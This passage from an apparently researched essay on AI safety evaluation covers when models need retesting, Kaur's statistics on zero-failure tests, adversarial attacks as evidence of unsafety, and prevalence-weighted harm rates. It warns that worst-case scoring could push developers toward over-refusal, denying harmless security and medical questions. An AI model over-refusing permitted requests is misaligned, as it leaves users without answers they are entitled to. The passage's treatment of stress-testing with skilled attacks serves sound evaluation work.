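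Frequent retesting costs money, which would be hardest on smaller companies. But if only the shares of request types change, the operator just has to recalculate its results, and if a new type of request appears, it only has to test prompts of that type. EU product guidance already takes this approach. CERRE explains that after a substantial modification, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect. Operators can also avoid some reviews by promising a less impressive number that covers a wider range of mixes. If the hypothetical operator had promised a refusal rate below 7%, that year's change in mix would not have required a review.

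A fixed schedule would still be a sensible backup, since monitoring can miss things. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates to a system add up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra burden. Regulators could also check then whether the users have changed.

### When tests should look for the worst case

When the danger is severe, deliberate misuse, security researchers have good reason to reject the assumption made so far that a test should represent the model's users. Someone who wants help making a weapon won't send typical prompts and can keep trying until one works. Such people may be a tiny share of users, so an average over typical traffic would barely reflect how the model responds to them.

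Kaur calculates what a test with no failures can prove. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or only half that many. If the model answers 458 independent prompts without a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of ten. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate equally well takes about 4,600 prompts. For rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds. Kaur therefore thinks evaluators can use ordinary benchmarks to certify that common harms are rare enough, but should stop asking for larger benchmarks to rule out the rarest harms.

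Skilled attacks can provide much stronger evidence than ordinary prompts, as long as they work on unsafe models and usually fail on safe ones. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get that much evidence. If the attack instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure reduces the odds by only a third.

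These success rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because evaluators would need models already known to be safe or unsafe. But the reasoning seems right for biological weapons or major cyberattacks, where one success could do enormous damage. A worst-case test also doesn't depend on a particular mix of queries, so a shift from coding to health questions can't make it out of date.

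The same approach works badly for over-refusal and fairness. Almost any model will wrongly refuse some harmless prompt, so the worst case is nearly always a refusal and doesn't help compare models. Hard prompts can also greatly overstate how often users encounter a problem, as the harassment figures for GPT-5.4 showed. A developer judged only on its worst case could improve its score by refusing more, which would deny answers to people with harmless questions about security or medicine.

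For harms between these extremes, evaluators need to know how common the requests are. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real queries that make such requests. In their test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. By their formula, about 1 in 100,000 of all WildChat queries would get a harmful answer about self-harm, and 9 in 1,000 would get one involving sexual content. (They report 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) These rates apply only to WildChat's users, so a service for troubled teenagers would have to calculate its own.

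Some risks, such as self-harm, need both kinds of test. The harm is severe, but most people who raise the subject are not attackers and may describe their feelings indirectly or over many messages. A search for the prompt that produces the worst answer could miss how the model usually treats these people. A representative sample of their conversations would show this, but it might not include a rare but fatal reply.

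Worst-case results go out of date for different reasons than averages do. Attackers learn new methods and share them, and a growing user base makes more attempts, so a model that resisted every known attack in January may fail by June. A certificate against severe misuse should therefore expire after a short period, or sooner if anyone finds an attack that works.
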